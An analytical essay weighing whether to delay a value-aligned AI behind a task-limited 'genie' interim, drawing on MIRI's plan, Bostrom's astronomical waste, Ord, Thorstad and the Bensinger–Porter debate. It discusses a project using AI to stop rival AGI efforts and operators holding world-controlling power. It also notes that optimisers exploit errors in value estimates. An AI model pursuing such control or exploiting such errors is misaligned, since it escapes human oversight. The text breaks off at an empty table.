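# The moral costs of delaying a value-aligned AI through an interim stage

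## The two-stage plan and what waiting could cost

Some proposals for introducing very advanced artificial intelligence have two stages. People first build an AI that does particular jobs on request, and they use it to prevent a catastrophe, above all one caused by another AI. Later, perhaps after years or even centuries, they build an AI that they trust to act on human values by its own judgement. The time between the two launches is the interim. Life during the interim continues roughly as it does today, so people still die of disease and old age, and humans and animals still suffer, although the later AI might have prevented much of this. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether to accept this harm. Some disagree about how much waiting improves the odds of a good outcome. Others could agree on the odds but still disagree about how much weight to give a lost year or a lost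 life.

### Task-limited and value-aligned AI

In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the two kinds of AI their best-known names, genie and sovereign. According to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 15*, which summarizes the book's tenth chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range objectives. A task-limited AI is a genie, and a value-aligned AI is a sovereign that acts over the long term in line with what people value or would value on reflection. If told to cure cancer, a task-limited AI looks for a cure, checks its plan with whoever gave the order, and stops when the job is done. A value-aligned AI works out for itself whether curing cancer should come first, and what should happen in the thousand years after that.

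"What people would value on reflection" needs a definition before anyone can build a machine around it, and the best-known attempt is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. CEV applies this reasoning to humanity as a whole and takes it much further. The AI works out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they would like to be and had grown up further together, and it acts where those extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, settled preference of 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one of 60%, so agreement is not decided by majority vote. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and if people's wishes vary too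 widely to extrapolate, it should visibly stop rather than guess. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, reserves the scheme for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about a first attempt.

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives four reasons to expect a task-limited AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) to be easier to make safe. First, the AI can ask its users questions before and during a job, provided it notices that something is ambiguous. Second, it needs only as much power as the job requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Third, its jobs end. Once an AI with the goal of painting one car pink has done so, it gains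 nothing by turning the rest of the universe into pink cars. Fourth, its makers have less to explain. Conveying what "cure cancer" means, including that the cure must not kill the patient, is difficult, but probably less difficult than conveying everything that makes an outcome good or bad. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* adds that people can treat an AI that follows instructions and checks back as a collaborator in keeping it aligned while it grows smarter. Even so, Arbital describes the improvement as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

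In the comments on the Arbital page, a critic addressed as Paul (evidently the alignment researcher Paul Christiano) objected that a genie needs a human involved in every medium-term and long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. He thought an AI that predicted its users' orders could do the same work, and that its wrong guesses would mostly be harmless. The defender of genies in that exchange put the chance that a sovereign is much harder to build than a genie at more than 50%, but gave some probability to nearly all the difficulty being in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify at all. In that case, going from a genie to a sovereign would add perhaps 1% to the work, and building a genie first would have very little benefit.

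Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, went further in the discussion below Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022). She argued that what a given agent wants is a natural concept that probably has a fairly short mathematical description, while the last three words of "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" hide a great deal of complexity. Yudkowsky answered that nobody has a human utility function to copy. An AI would have to infer people's preferences about drastic and unfamiliar options from data its makers had gathered while AIs were still weak, and a strong AI can fool the human judges. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, conceded that a task-limited AI might not be strictly easier. But he did not think anyone could get CEV running within months or a few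 years of the first AGI, which is all the time there would be without a task-limited AI to hold off other projects. If Kosoy is right about the mathematics, his reply is weaker, because anyone trying to build the task-limited AI would have the same limited time.

A task-limited AI also carries a danger that a value-aligned one mostly lacks, because someone keeps giving it orders for as long as the interim lasts. Arbital calls this ongoing moral hazard. The system's users are continually tempted to use it for their own benefit, while the makers of an autonomous, value-aligned AI face that temptation mainly during development, before they have any special power. Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology* therefore describes fully autonomous AI as the hardest kind to build and the one with the least moral hazard. Bostrom also thought the safety ranking was less obvious than it seems once dependence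 on a single human is considered.

### The plan as MIRI set it out

The fullest short statement of the two-stage plan comes from MIRI (2017), in the strategic background to that year's fundraiser. MIRI worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have had to come before. In chronological order, the plan starts with a careful, well-guarded project that has a lead over its rivals. The project builds what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, a system made as safe as its developers can manage and with only the capabilities the job requires. It uses the system to automate a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, enough to end the "acute risk period" in which somebody's AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. (A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* recalls talk at MIRI of melting all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs,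 as one way to do this.) People use the stable period that follows to improve their judgement and to solve the full alignment problem for autonomous systems. Finally, humanity works out the best long-run future it can for all sentient beings and brings it about.

MIRI gave two reasons for the order. First, very little is known with confidence about what a desirable long-term future looks like, so anyone who rushes to lock one in is likely to make catastrophic mistakes, both in choosing the goal and in pursuing it. Second, as long as AGI threatens a catastrophe within decades, people must make every decision under time pressure, and MIRI expected irreversible choices about the long term to go catastrophically badly under that pressure. The stable period, which resembles what other writers call the long reflection, is meant to remove it. MIRI did not specify how long the period should last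 or claim that the sequence was likely to happen. It described the sequence as its "mainline" account of how things would have gone if they went well, and it knew of no existing project that met the conditions for the first step.

The preference for two stages was fairly new. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues against an earlier plan, from around 2013, for a small team to directly build a world-altering AI with the right values, because no such team could become confident enough to justify launching it. One commenter there thinks the switch to a task-limited AI happened around 2016 but isn't sure of the year, and another doubts that the earlier plan was ever MIRI's main one.

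MIRI has since lost most of its hope that technical work will be done in time, and in 2023 it began to prioritise policy and communications over research. It now favours an international halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes stopping dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risks. MIRI (2026) still considers catastrophe the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

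### Four kinds of cost

If the plan works and the interim begins, the most obvious moral cost is that people will die whom a value-aligned AI could have kept alive had it arrived sooner. Some of them will miss a far longer and better life by a few years. The second is that humans and animals will continue to suffer. The size of both depends partly on how people use the AI they already have, since a system that can end the acute risk period could presumably also work on some diseases. However, MIRI's minimal version has few capabilities beyond those needed to end that period.

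A less familiar harm of delay is the loss of cosmic resources. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach, so each year of delay shrinks what a future civilisation could use. Bostrom's estimate, mentioned in *Superintelligence 8*, is that there is room for 10^58 human lives in computer emulation. The loss of the good lives that delay prevents is called astronomical waste.

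The fourth cost is the entrenchment of present arrangements. An interim that "otherwise leaves the world much as it is" also leaves current holders of power in place, along with laws and customs that later generations might have thrown out. Advanced AI could make such arrangements last. *AGI and lock in* argues that a digital system could store a detailed set of values with so little chance of error that they would survive for millions or even billions of years, and that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could wipe out well-distributed copies. Unlike deaths, entrenchment does not build up at a steady rate, so a long interim might do no harm of this kind or might forfeit most of the future.

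### When waiting wins

All positions on the interim, whatever moral outlook they start from, have to make the same comparison. Call P0 the chance that direct launch succeeds: people launch an AI meant to be value-aligned as soon as they can build one, and it really is value-aligned. Call P1 the chance that a launch after the interim succeeds, where P1 already allows for the possibility that humanity never gets through the interim. Finally, let L be the share of the value of success that waiting loses. If an immediate success is worth 1 and a failure is worth 0, direct launch has an expected value of P0 and waiting has an expected value of P1 × (1 − L). Waiting wins when

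P1 × (1 − L) > P0, which is the same as L < 1 − P0/P1.

If, for illustration, P0 is 50% and P1 is 60%, then P0/P1 is five sixths, and waiting is better as long as L is below one sixth. The gain of ten percentage points in safety would justify losing up to a sixth of the value that success would have brought.

The same case can be pictured as a hundred possible worlds. Suppose, for simplicity, that waiting works in all fifty worlds where direct launch would have worked and in ten others, and that L is one tenth. In the fifty, waiting loses a tenth of a success each time, or five successes in total. In the ten, it gains nine tenths of a success each time, or nine in total. In the remaining forty, both plans fail, so the delay loses nothing because there was no good future to postpone. Waiting therefore causes a loss only to the extent that direct launch would have worked. Many of the people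 who die during the interim would have died anyway, and sooner, if direct launch had gone badly, which is easy to forget because one naturally compares their deaths with a world in which the early launch went well. Someone who gives direct launch a 5% chance of working and waiting a 60% chance should be willing to lose up to eleven twelfths of the value of success, but if the chances are 59% and 60%, the limit falls to one sixtieth.

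P1 deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because it is the product of three probabilities. It would be 60% if the task-limited AI had an 80% chance of working, the interim then had a 90% chance of holding, and the second stage then had a five-in-six chance of succeeding (again, invented figures). If people learned nothing during the years of waiting, and the second stage had the same 50% chance as direct launch, P1 would fall to 36%, and waiting would be the worse choice even if the delay did no harm. Given the same figures for the first two steps, the interim has to raise the final launch's chance of success from 50% to about 70% just to match direct launch. The moral hazard of a task-limited AI is one of the ways the interim can fail to hold, so it lowers P1.

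The comparison is crude in at least two ways. It ignores the good that people would enjoy during the interim even if the second stage failed. It also treats every failure as worth nothing, when some could be worse than nothing. Bensinger used this second point to support waiting, arguing that a CEV that is only 95% right carries a far larger risk of vast suffering than an equally flawed AI whose task is to put a strawberry on a plate. If a failed launch is as bad as a successful one is good, and equally bad under either plan, the break-even value of L in the 50% and 60% case rises from one sixth to one third.

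Most of the moral disagreement is about L. Someone who counts every life the reachable universe could ever hold will see a century's delay as losing a tiny fraction of the total. L is 1 for an eighty-year-old woman who cares about living to see the second stage but will die before it begins.

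## Why a small gain in safety can outweigh a long delay

On an impersonal view, possible future people count, so failing to create good lives is a loss even if nobody exists to experience the loss. Bostrom argued in 2003 that someone who holds this view should accept an enormously long delay in return for a very small gain in safety, even though almost the whole universe goes unused in the meantime. His argument assumes that the wait itself is safe, and its conclusion depends far more on that assumption than on the number of stars.

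### How many lives a delay could prevent

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live on the resources that stars now burn without benefiting anyone. It cites an earlier estimate that at least 10^46 potential lives are lost for every century humanity delays settling its supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. That estimate assumed that people could make productive use of everything lost, which no known technology comes close to doing, so Bostrom made a more cautious one.

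The Virgo Supercluster contains roughly 10^13 stars. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could perhaps use one star to perform 10^42 computing operations a second, while a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. If a computer simulation of a brain can have a person's experiences, each star could support 10^25 minds and the supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts about a century, a century of delay prevents about 10^38 lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, and Bostrom rounded the loss to 10^29 lives for each second of delay.

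For readers who doubt that simulated minds would matter morally, he gave another figure. If about 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10^13 lives, over a thousand times the number of people alive today. The supercluster is only a small part of what humanity might reach, but the larger the region we consider, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation will have settled part of it first.

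Bostrom considered and rejected the conclusion that hurrying is the best thing anyone could do. These numbers seem to support it, because by this count few other acts would do as much good as reaching the stars one second sooner.

### The exchange rate between delay and risk

A delay loses a small part of a long future, while an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, loses nearly all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people today can realistically change the date of space settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He did not show his calculation, but simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If the usable future lasts a billion years and its value is spread evenly over that time, a delay of ten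 million years loses one percent of the total.

The result of this calculation does not depend on how many lives the supercluster could hold. Whether the figure is 10^38 minds or 10^23 biological people, it multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe equally, so only the share of the total lost in each case matters. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) used the same reasoning to reject what he called a "grand strategy of haste".

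The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, also called *Astronomical waste*, compares the expected losses from delay and from existential risk over a single decade. The universe has lasted about ten billion years, so one wouldn't expect natural processes to destroy much more than one part in ten billion of its potential value each year. A decade of delay would then lose about a billionth of that value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe during the same decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

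If waiting raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, it is better as long as it loses less than a sixth of the value of success. A sixth of a billion years is about 167 million years. Even a rise from 50% to 51% would justify losing one part in 51, or nearly 20 million years. This is about twice Bostrom's figure because here only about half of all worlds have a good future to delay. To justify a delay of one century, safety would have to rise by only about five millionths of a percentage point.

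Nobody can estimate probabilities that finely. In practice, someone who accepts the argument can ignore the resources lost in any wait of a few centuries, or even a few thousand years, and ask only which plan is more likely to succeed. That isn't yet a reason to wait. Bostrom's maxim for utilitarians was to minimise existential risk, and a person who thinks direct launch is the safer plan can follow it just as faithfully. (He thought speed mattered much more on a person-affecting view, which considers only existing people and those who will exist anyway.)

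### What the expansion of the universe takes away

The billion years in this arithmetic is a round number. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates how quickly the reachable universe shrinks. The space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an increasing rate, so a signal that leaves Earth today can reach only the about 20 billion galaxies that now lie within 16.5 billion light years. That limit moves inwards by about one light year each year, and about three galaxies a year pass permanently out of reach.

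Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies. By Ord's estimates, a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02% of them, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. At that rate, a rise from 50% to 60% in the chance of success would make up for a delay of more than 800 million years. The burning of stars adds little to the loss, because the smallest last for trillions of years and new ones will keep forming for at least as long.

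Starting to settle other galaxies need not take long either. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) sketched a way to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines would dismantle Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors. This would take about 31 years, because each new collector would help power the work. If each probe carried a 30-gram replicator, the launches would need at most about six hours of the Sun's output. The design relies on technology that doesn't exist, and Armstrong and Sandberg considered their assumptions about intergalactic dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. But even an error of a factor of a thousand in their estimate would make little difference on a cosmic scale.

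The speed of the probes makes a much bigger difference. At half the speed of light they could reach about 116 million galaxies, at 80% about 762 million, and at 99% about 4.1 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies and assumed that the probes slow down as space expands, so even their highest figure is well below Ord's. According to Ord, the proportion of galaxies lost to delay hardly varies with speed. A civilisation that waited a billion years and used the time to learn to travel at 80% rather than 50% of light speed would lose about a fifth of the galaxies within its range, but would still reach about five times as many as if it had left at once. Ord concluded that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the speed of travel, the chance of getting there or the quality of what people do on arrival by one part in five billion.

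Ord's figures assume the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. He mentioned some evidence against that model, and if it is wrong, someone will have to redo the calculation. Other civilisations could also claim galaxies while humanity waits. But if nobody can travel faster than light, each year of delay would move the border with a rival by less than a light year, which is very little compared with the distances between galaxies.

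### Adding up lives and discounting time

One of Bostrom's two conditions on what counts as valuable is that value adds up across people, so that a happy life doesn't count for less because many others are happy too. He thought the conclusion would still hold if a significant part of what matters adds up this way, even if another part, such as diversity, grows more slowly as the population increases.

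The case for waiting may hold even if a thousandth galaxy full of happy people adds much less value than the first did. Someone who believes this will mind losing one part in five billion of the galaxies even less than Bostrom did. But for her, the future no longer overwhelmingly outweighs the present. If a universe full of people is only a few times as good as one thriving planet, she can't dismiss the deaths and suffering of an interim as too small to affect the answer.

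The other condition is that a good counts equally whenever it happens. Bostrom said that the argument still works with "some degree" of discounting, but that degree is small. If a good loses 1% of its moral weight for each year it lies in the future, a rise in the chance of safety from 50% to 60% would justify a delay of about 18 years instead of 167 million, and a rise from 50% to 51% would justify only two years. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, the limits are about 180 and 20 years. Bostrom's ranking of safety over speed therefore still holds for a delay of a few decades if the rate is very low and the gain in safety is several percentage points, but it no longer holds for a delay of millions of years.

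Utilitarians mostly reject this kind of discounting because it makes a person's pain matter less just because of when it occurs. Bostrom admitted that they might have trouble rejecting it completely if their actions could affect infinitely many people, a possibility he set aside. Ord has described the impatience-based case for faster progress as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". I think the objection is right only for discounting value itself. The calculation should still include a discount for the chance that the future never arrives.

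### Whether an earlier future is a longer one

So far we have assumed that a delay makes the good future start later without changing when it ends. Whether that is correct depends on what ends the future. Ord examined this question in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) by imagining that progress of every kind, including in science, institutions and morals, was moved forward by one year.

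If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance because the Sun burns out, bringing progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final and presumably much higher quality. If the date depends on progress, perhaps because people eventually invent something that kills them, the end also comes a year sooner. Humanity then loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in exchange. Ord compared this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

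The same reasoning applies in reverse to a delay. Waiting a year loses a year of the best period if the end date is fixed, but if the end moves back too, waiting adds a year of ordinary life and loses nothing later. The philosopher William MacAskill raised a third possibility in a comment on Ord's wider framework. If value comes from a fixed stock of resources and the end date moves, changing the speed of progress leaves the total value unchanged. A delay would then lose only the resources that disappear in the meantime, a loss Ord estimates at one part in five billion a year for galaxies.

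*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies to Ord that futures with an external end probably last longer and so contain most of the value at stake. Someone unsure which kind of future lies ahead should therefore act as if the end date is fixed, which favours speed. This is a reasonable answer to Ord, but it is a weaker argument against an interim than it seems, because the longer the future, the smaller the share that one year represents. Even if the future had to end exactly 10,000 years from now, raising the chance of success from 50% to 60% would justify waiting nearly 1,700 years.

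One version of the reply would seriously weaken the argument. If value grew by 1% every year up to a fixed end, each year of delay would lose about 1% of the total, the same effect as a 1% discount rate. But it is hard to see how that growth could last. In 10,000 years it would multiply the value of a year by about 10^43, and the number of galaxies to spread that value across is limited.

An interim also differs from the uniform shift that Ord imagined, because it delays only the launch of a value-aligned AI. Research and politics continue, and the plan depends on improvements in some of these areas. Ord called advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress" and treated it as a separate question. But the dangers from weapons and political conflict also continue during an interim.

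### When the interim is dangerous

The loss of galaxies is so slow that even a small danger during the interim swamps it. Let h be the hazard, here the chance per year of an irrecoverable loss, given that none has happened yet. Such a loss might come from a war, an engineered disease, or a group that seizes control of the task-limited AI for good. Let q be the chance that the second launch succeeds provided the interim holds. If the interim lasts T years, the overall chance of success is

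P1 = q × (1 − h)^T.

If we ignore the tiny loss of resources, waiting is better only while P1, the overall chance of success with an interim, stays above P0, the chance that direct launch succeeds. Suppose direct launch has a 50% chance of success, launch after a completed interim has a 51% chance, and the hazard during the interim is 0.1% a year. P1 falls from 51% to about 50.5% after ten years and to just below 50% after 20. The hazard therefore cancels the gain in about 20 years, whereas the same gain would justify nearly 20 million years of delay if lost resources were the only harm.

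The longest interim that each gain in safety can justify falls in proportion as the yearly risk rises:

| Yearly risk of irrecoverable loss | Chance of success rises from 50% to 51% | Chance of success rises from 50% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None (resource loss only, spread over a billion years) | about 20 million years | about 167 million years |
| 0.001% | about 2,000 years | about 18,000 years |
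| 0.01% | about 200 years | about 1,800 years |
| 0.1% | about 20 years | about 180 years |
| 1% | about 2 years | about 18 years |

These figures assume that the whole gain is available however long the interim lasts. If people need 50 years to learn what raises the chance from 50% to 60%, they face 50 years of risk first. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the overall chance is about 57%, which is still better than 50%, but at 1% a year it is about 36%.

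The philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) cites two estimates of existential risk this century, Ord's of about one in six and a median of 19% from people at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year. At that rate, a gain in safety from 50% to 60% would justify about 80 years of waiting, and a gain from 50% to 51% about nine. An interim should be safer than that, because a working task-limited AI would prevent the catastrophes that other AIs might cause, though it would add the danger that its users abuse it. If the remaining risk were a tenth as large, the longest justifiable interim would be about ten times as long.

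### How large the future is likely to be

Thorstad argued that many writers place far too high a value on reducing existential risk, even if more good lives make the world better and people should judge actions by their results. He accepted both assumptions for the sake of argument.

One of Thorstad's examples comes from a later paper by Bostrom. Bostrom reasoned that if Earth could support a billion people for a billion years, 10^16 lives lie ahead, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 10^8 lives. But humanity would have to survive ten million centuries to reach the full total. Thorstad calculated that even a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long would require keeping the risk below roughly two in a million in every century. Many estimates of the risk this century are around 100,000 times higher. People alive now may be able to reduce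 the risk in their own century, but they have little control over the risk in later ones.

Persistent risk also shrinks the future humanity can expect. If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries, compared with about 99 if the risk is 1%. At 20%, Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives falls to four billion, about half the number of people alive today, and an estimate of 10^36 lives across the Milky Way falls to 4 × 10^25.

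Thorstad also objected that such estimates count the people a region could hold rather than the people who will live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries, and one projection he cited implies that at most about 30 billion people have yet to be born. Settling space might not increase the population as quickly as its supporters expect, since people who arrive on an empty planet have little reason to leave until it fills up. He allowed that digital minds designed to value expansion might spread much faster.

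None of this changes very much how long a delay a given gain in safety can justify. Suppose that a risk of 0.1% a year continues forever, including after a successful launch. The good future then lasts about a thousand years on average instead of billions, but it shrinks equally for a direct launch and for a launch after an interim, so the table's limits for a 0.1% risk stay the same. However, a shorter future contains fewer lives to weigh against those of people alive now. If only a few billion future lives are at stake, the deaths of existing people during the interim are no longer negligible, and a purely impersonal calculation has to include them.

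Thorstad reached the surprising conclusion that a high existential risk weakens the case for reducing it if the risk continues in later centuries, because humanity will then probably not survive long enough to enjoy the benefit. The best way to avoid this conclusion is to accept what he called the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad doubted this hypothesis, but MIRI's plan to end the acute risk period depends on something close to it.

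The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025) that the hypothesis needn't be likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity could ever bring the risk of extinction close to zero, and a 10% chance that it would survive other dangers long enough to do so. Preventing a catastrophe today would then be worth a hundredth of the usual estimate. A number like 10^52 remains enormous even after Thorstad's corrections remove several zeros.

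That argument works only if one is willing to base the decision on a small chance of an enormous future. In the discussion below *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, one commenter objected that in ordinary life the expected payoff of an offer often goes down as the promised reward goes up. Another pointed out that the argument now depends on a technology powerful enough to remove nearly all other risks, which many people don't believe in. The problem of tiny probabilities applies to waiting a century to gain five millionths of a percentage point, but not to an interim with a real prospect of raising the chance of success from 50% to 60%.

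Another commenter thought the better answer to Thorstad was that a civilisation spread over several star systems would be almost impossible to destroy. Ord made a similar point about independent settlements. If they are right, keeping everyone on Earth during the interim would rule out one of the main ways of lowering the risk, though the two-stage plan does not require people to stay there.

A very long interim would also need many generations to cooperate. Thorstad described the control of existential risk as a coordination problem in which each generation makes sacrifices to be careful, most of the benefit goes to people not yet born, and nobody can punish later generations for being reckless. If a completed interim would raise the chance of success from 50% to 60%, one generation that runs a 10% risk of ruin would lower the overall chance to 54%. A second such generation would lower it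 to 48.6%, which is worse than the 50% chance from launching directly.

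## What a careful second stage is meant to gain

An interim is worth its dangers only if people use it to make the second launch better than a direct launch would have been. Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued in 2022 that they would, in a long comment exchange with Mitchell Porter under Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Both wanted to end up with an AI that acts on something like CEV. Bensinger thought humanity would need decades of work with real AGI to get there, plus the equivalent of centuries of progress in understanding human values.

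### Practice before anything irreversible

Early versions of complicated machines have bugs. If a task-limited AI's limits hold, a bug spoils one job, and people can switch the system off and find out what went wrong. The same bug may be permanent in an AI that is already running the long-term future. Bensinger imagined people aligning a weak system well enough to use it safely, using it to help align a somewhat stronger one, and then repeating the process. Each step tests whether their methods still work on a more capable system.

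The kind of mistake an AI makes about human values matters as much as its size. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion, pointed out that an estimate of human values within 5% of the truth in every situation would produce a future within 5% of the best possible. An estimate that is wildly wrong in 5% of situations is more dangerous, especially if it rates something far too highly, because an AI looking for the highest-scoring outcome will tend to find those situations. Years of practice could expose some of these mistakes, but probably not all, since an AI that does bounded jobs rarely meets the extreme situations in which the estimate fails.

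Yudkowsky had already ruled out CEV for a first attempt. He expected even a task-limited AI to be too hard for today's developers, and thought that a miracle that made one work would still not be enough to get CEV right.

### Moral understanding and consent

Bensinger also wanted time to learn how human brains encode morality and how moral reasoning works. MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays, two of them co-written with Fin Moorhouse, gives a historical reason for wanting that time. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishment, and often even the victims did not see that these were wrong. An AI faithful to the values of 1700 might have preserved all three. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the present has its own moral catastrophes. They point to the tens of billions of farmed animals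 that live in misery each year, and suggest that this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over the last few centuries.

Some moral disagreements that do little harm now could become extremely important later. Hedonists think that only conscious experience makes a life go well, while others also count things like knowledge and friendship. Today both groups want people to be healthy and educated. But a civilisation that can design minds could fill galaxies with machines that feel constant bliss and have no friends or knowledge. Hedonists might consider this close to the best possible future, while the others might consider it nearly worthless. Society could also go wrong over the rights of digital minds. It may wrong vast numbers of them if it treats them as property, but if it gives them all the vote, they may soon outnumber humans and take control of almost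 everything.

A supporter of direct launch can answer that CEV leaves such questions to the AI, but somebody still has to specify how the AI should extrapolate people's wishes. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* points out that people would come to value different things after different imagined processes of reflection, and that they have to choose now which process to trust. MacAskill is sympathetic to the idea that there are objective moral truths, but he has called it reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it.

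More time would also let more people take part in the choice. In one version of Bensinger's plan, the operators of the task-limited AI hold a long and serious debate with the rest of the world about whether to use CEV and, if so, which version. When Porter described the plan as taking over the world, Bensinger replied that a project that launches CEV immediately takes just as much control and spends less time deciding what to do with it. Outsiders might also catch mistakes the builders missed, but nothing in the plan forces a project that controls the only AGI to listen to them.

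### The option to launch early

The two-stage plan doesn't oblige anyone to wait for a fixed time. Bensinger pointed out that once a project has stopped other people from destroying the world with AGI, it can start work on CEV and launch soon if the work goes surprisingly fast. A task-limited AI therefore gives humanity the option to wait, and he didn't see how that option could make things worse.

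Bensinger's option is valuable only if people are willing to stop waiting and launch an unfinished design when the wait goes badly. Suppose launching immediately has a 50% chance of success, launching after the work is complete has a 60% chance, and each year of waiting carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. The work is equally likely to take five years or 100. A project that insists on finishing, however long it takes, has only about a 40% chance of success overall, because a century of risk greatly reduces its chances if the work is slow. A project that waits five years and then launches whether or not the work is complete has about a 52% chance, slightly better than launching immediately.

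Some writers with suffering-focused views add that arguments from option value depend on the right people making the later choice. Careful and compassionate people would choose well, but the worst suffering would probably come from futures in which such people had already lost control.

### The exchange between Bensinger and Porter

Porter objected mainly that Bensinger's plan needs flawed humans to hold superhuman power for a long time without making a disastrous mistake. He hoped instead that researchers would work out the theory of CEV before AGI existed and spread it widely, so that whoever built AGI first would know what to do with it. He admitted that this was utopian too. Bensinger said he might support Porter's approach if he were confident that AGI was more than 200 years away, but he thought something like eight or 25 years was much more likely. He therefore expected that for several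 years people would be able to build AGI but not yet make it value-aligned, and he wanted a plan for surviving that period.

Bensinger granted that a long enough wait would lose more than it gained. He thought the loss would come mainly from stars burning their fuel and galaxies moving out of reach. He was much less worried that waiting an extra five years would lead the operators to become corrupt or make an irreversible mistake. He asked why Porter thought three more years of waiting would be riskier than launching CEV with no experience of working AGI.

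Porter answered that the need for decades was only a guess. He saw great promise in metaethical.ai, June Ku's proposed blueprint, and expected AI to help complete the theory, partly by extracting the missing facts about human thinking from data on brains and behaviour. But he considered an interim order highly unstable, even if the US National Security Agency or the UN Security Council ran it. Controlling one kind of chip would not work forever, because people can compute in other ways. Whoever held the task-limited AI would be tempted to use it for other purposes and would become a kind of world government before anyone had settled how such a government should act. Porter predicted that people would complete CEV fairly quickly or not at all.

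Bensinger agreed that AI would speed up the work, and said this was why he spoke of decades or centuries of thinking instead of millennia. But he argued that people need an AI they can already trust before they can rely on its ethical arguments, and he was not reassured that unaligned systems might produce plausible ones. He also agreed that the interim would be fragile. People could ruin the future by using more AI capability than they knew how to align, by locking in present values, or by settling too soon on a theory of moral progress. Bensinger thought he and Porter disagreed only about how hard CEV is. Porter said he also doubted whether anyone could stop the world in this way, and said the present situation was as stable as things would ever be.

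Bensinger's argument works well for his example of a three-year wait. Even at a hazard of 1% a year, waiting three years would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch from 50% to a little under 52%. But he also said that the work needs decades, and at the same hazard a 30-year wait would have to raise the chance to nearly 68%. The yearly loss from receding galaxies is also so small that it could be the main loss from waiting only if the interim were almost perfectly safe. Porter's doubts about stability therefore matter more than Bensinger allowed.

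Porter's optimism about CEV supports the two-stage plan as well as his own. If AI can help finish the theory in a few years, the interim stage needs to last only that long. Bensinger added that anyone who expects CEV to be quick should expect a task-limited AI to be even quicker.

### The long reflection

Bensinger compared his interim to the long reflection, an idea that Ord and MacAskill popularized. Humanity would first reduce existential risk to a very low level, then put off irreversible projects, such as settling the galaxy, until it had spent a long time working out what is valuable. In interviews in 2018, MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people working on the question, in a society that had already dealt with problems like poverty and kept as many options open as possible. AIs would supply arguments and might create new moral experiences for people to learn from. Humans would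 make the judgements, at least at first, and might gradually hand more of them over to AIs.

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent defence of the idea, Ord did not mean it as an exact plan. Hanson (2021) objected in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that only a very intrusive world government could hold off irreversible change for so long.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists estimates of how long such a reflection should last. Ord suggested centuries or more, Greaves and colleagues perhaps tens of thousands of years, Wei Dai thousands or millions, and MacAskill perhaps a million. Bensinger thought these figures were far too long in calendar time, because he believed that emulations of human brains running on fast computers could complete the whole reflection in a few calendar years without being less thorough.

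Even a million years of reflection would lose few galaxies, but it would require an extraordinary level of safety. The last column of this table gives the yearly risk that would add up to a 10% chance of irrecoverable loss over the period of reflection.

| Length of the reflection | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Yearly risk that ruins one in ten |
|---|---|---|
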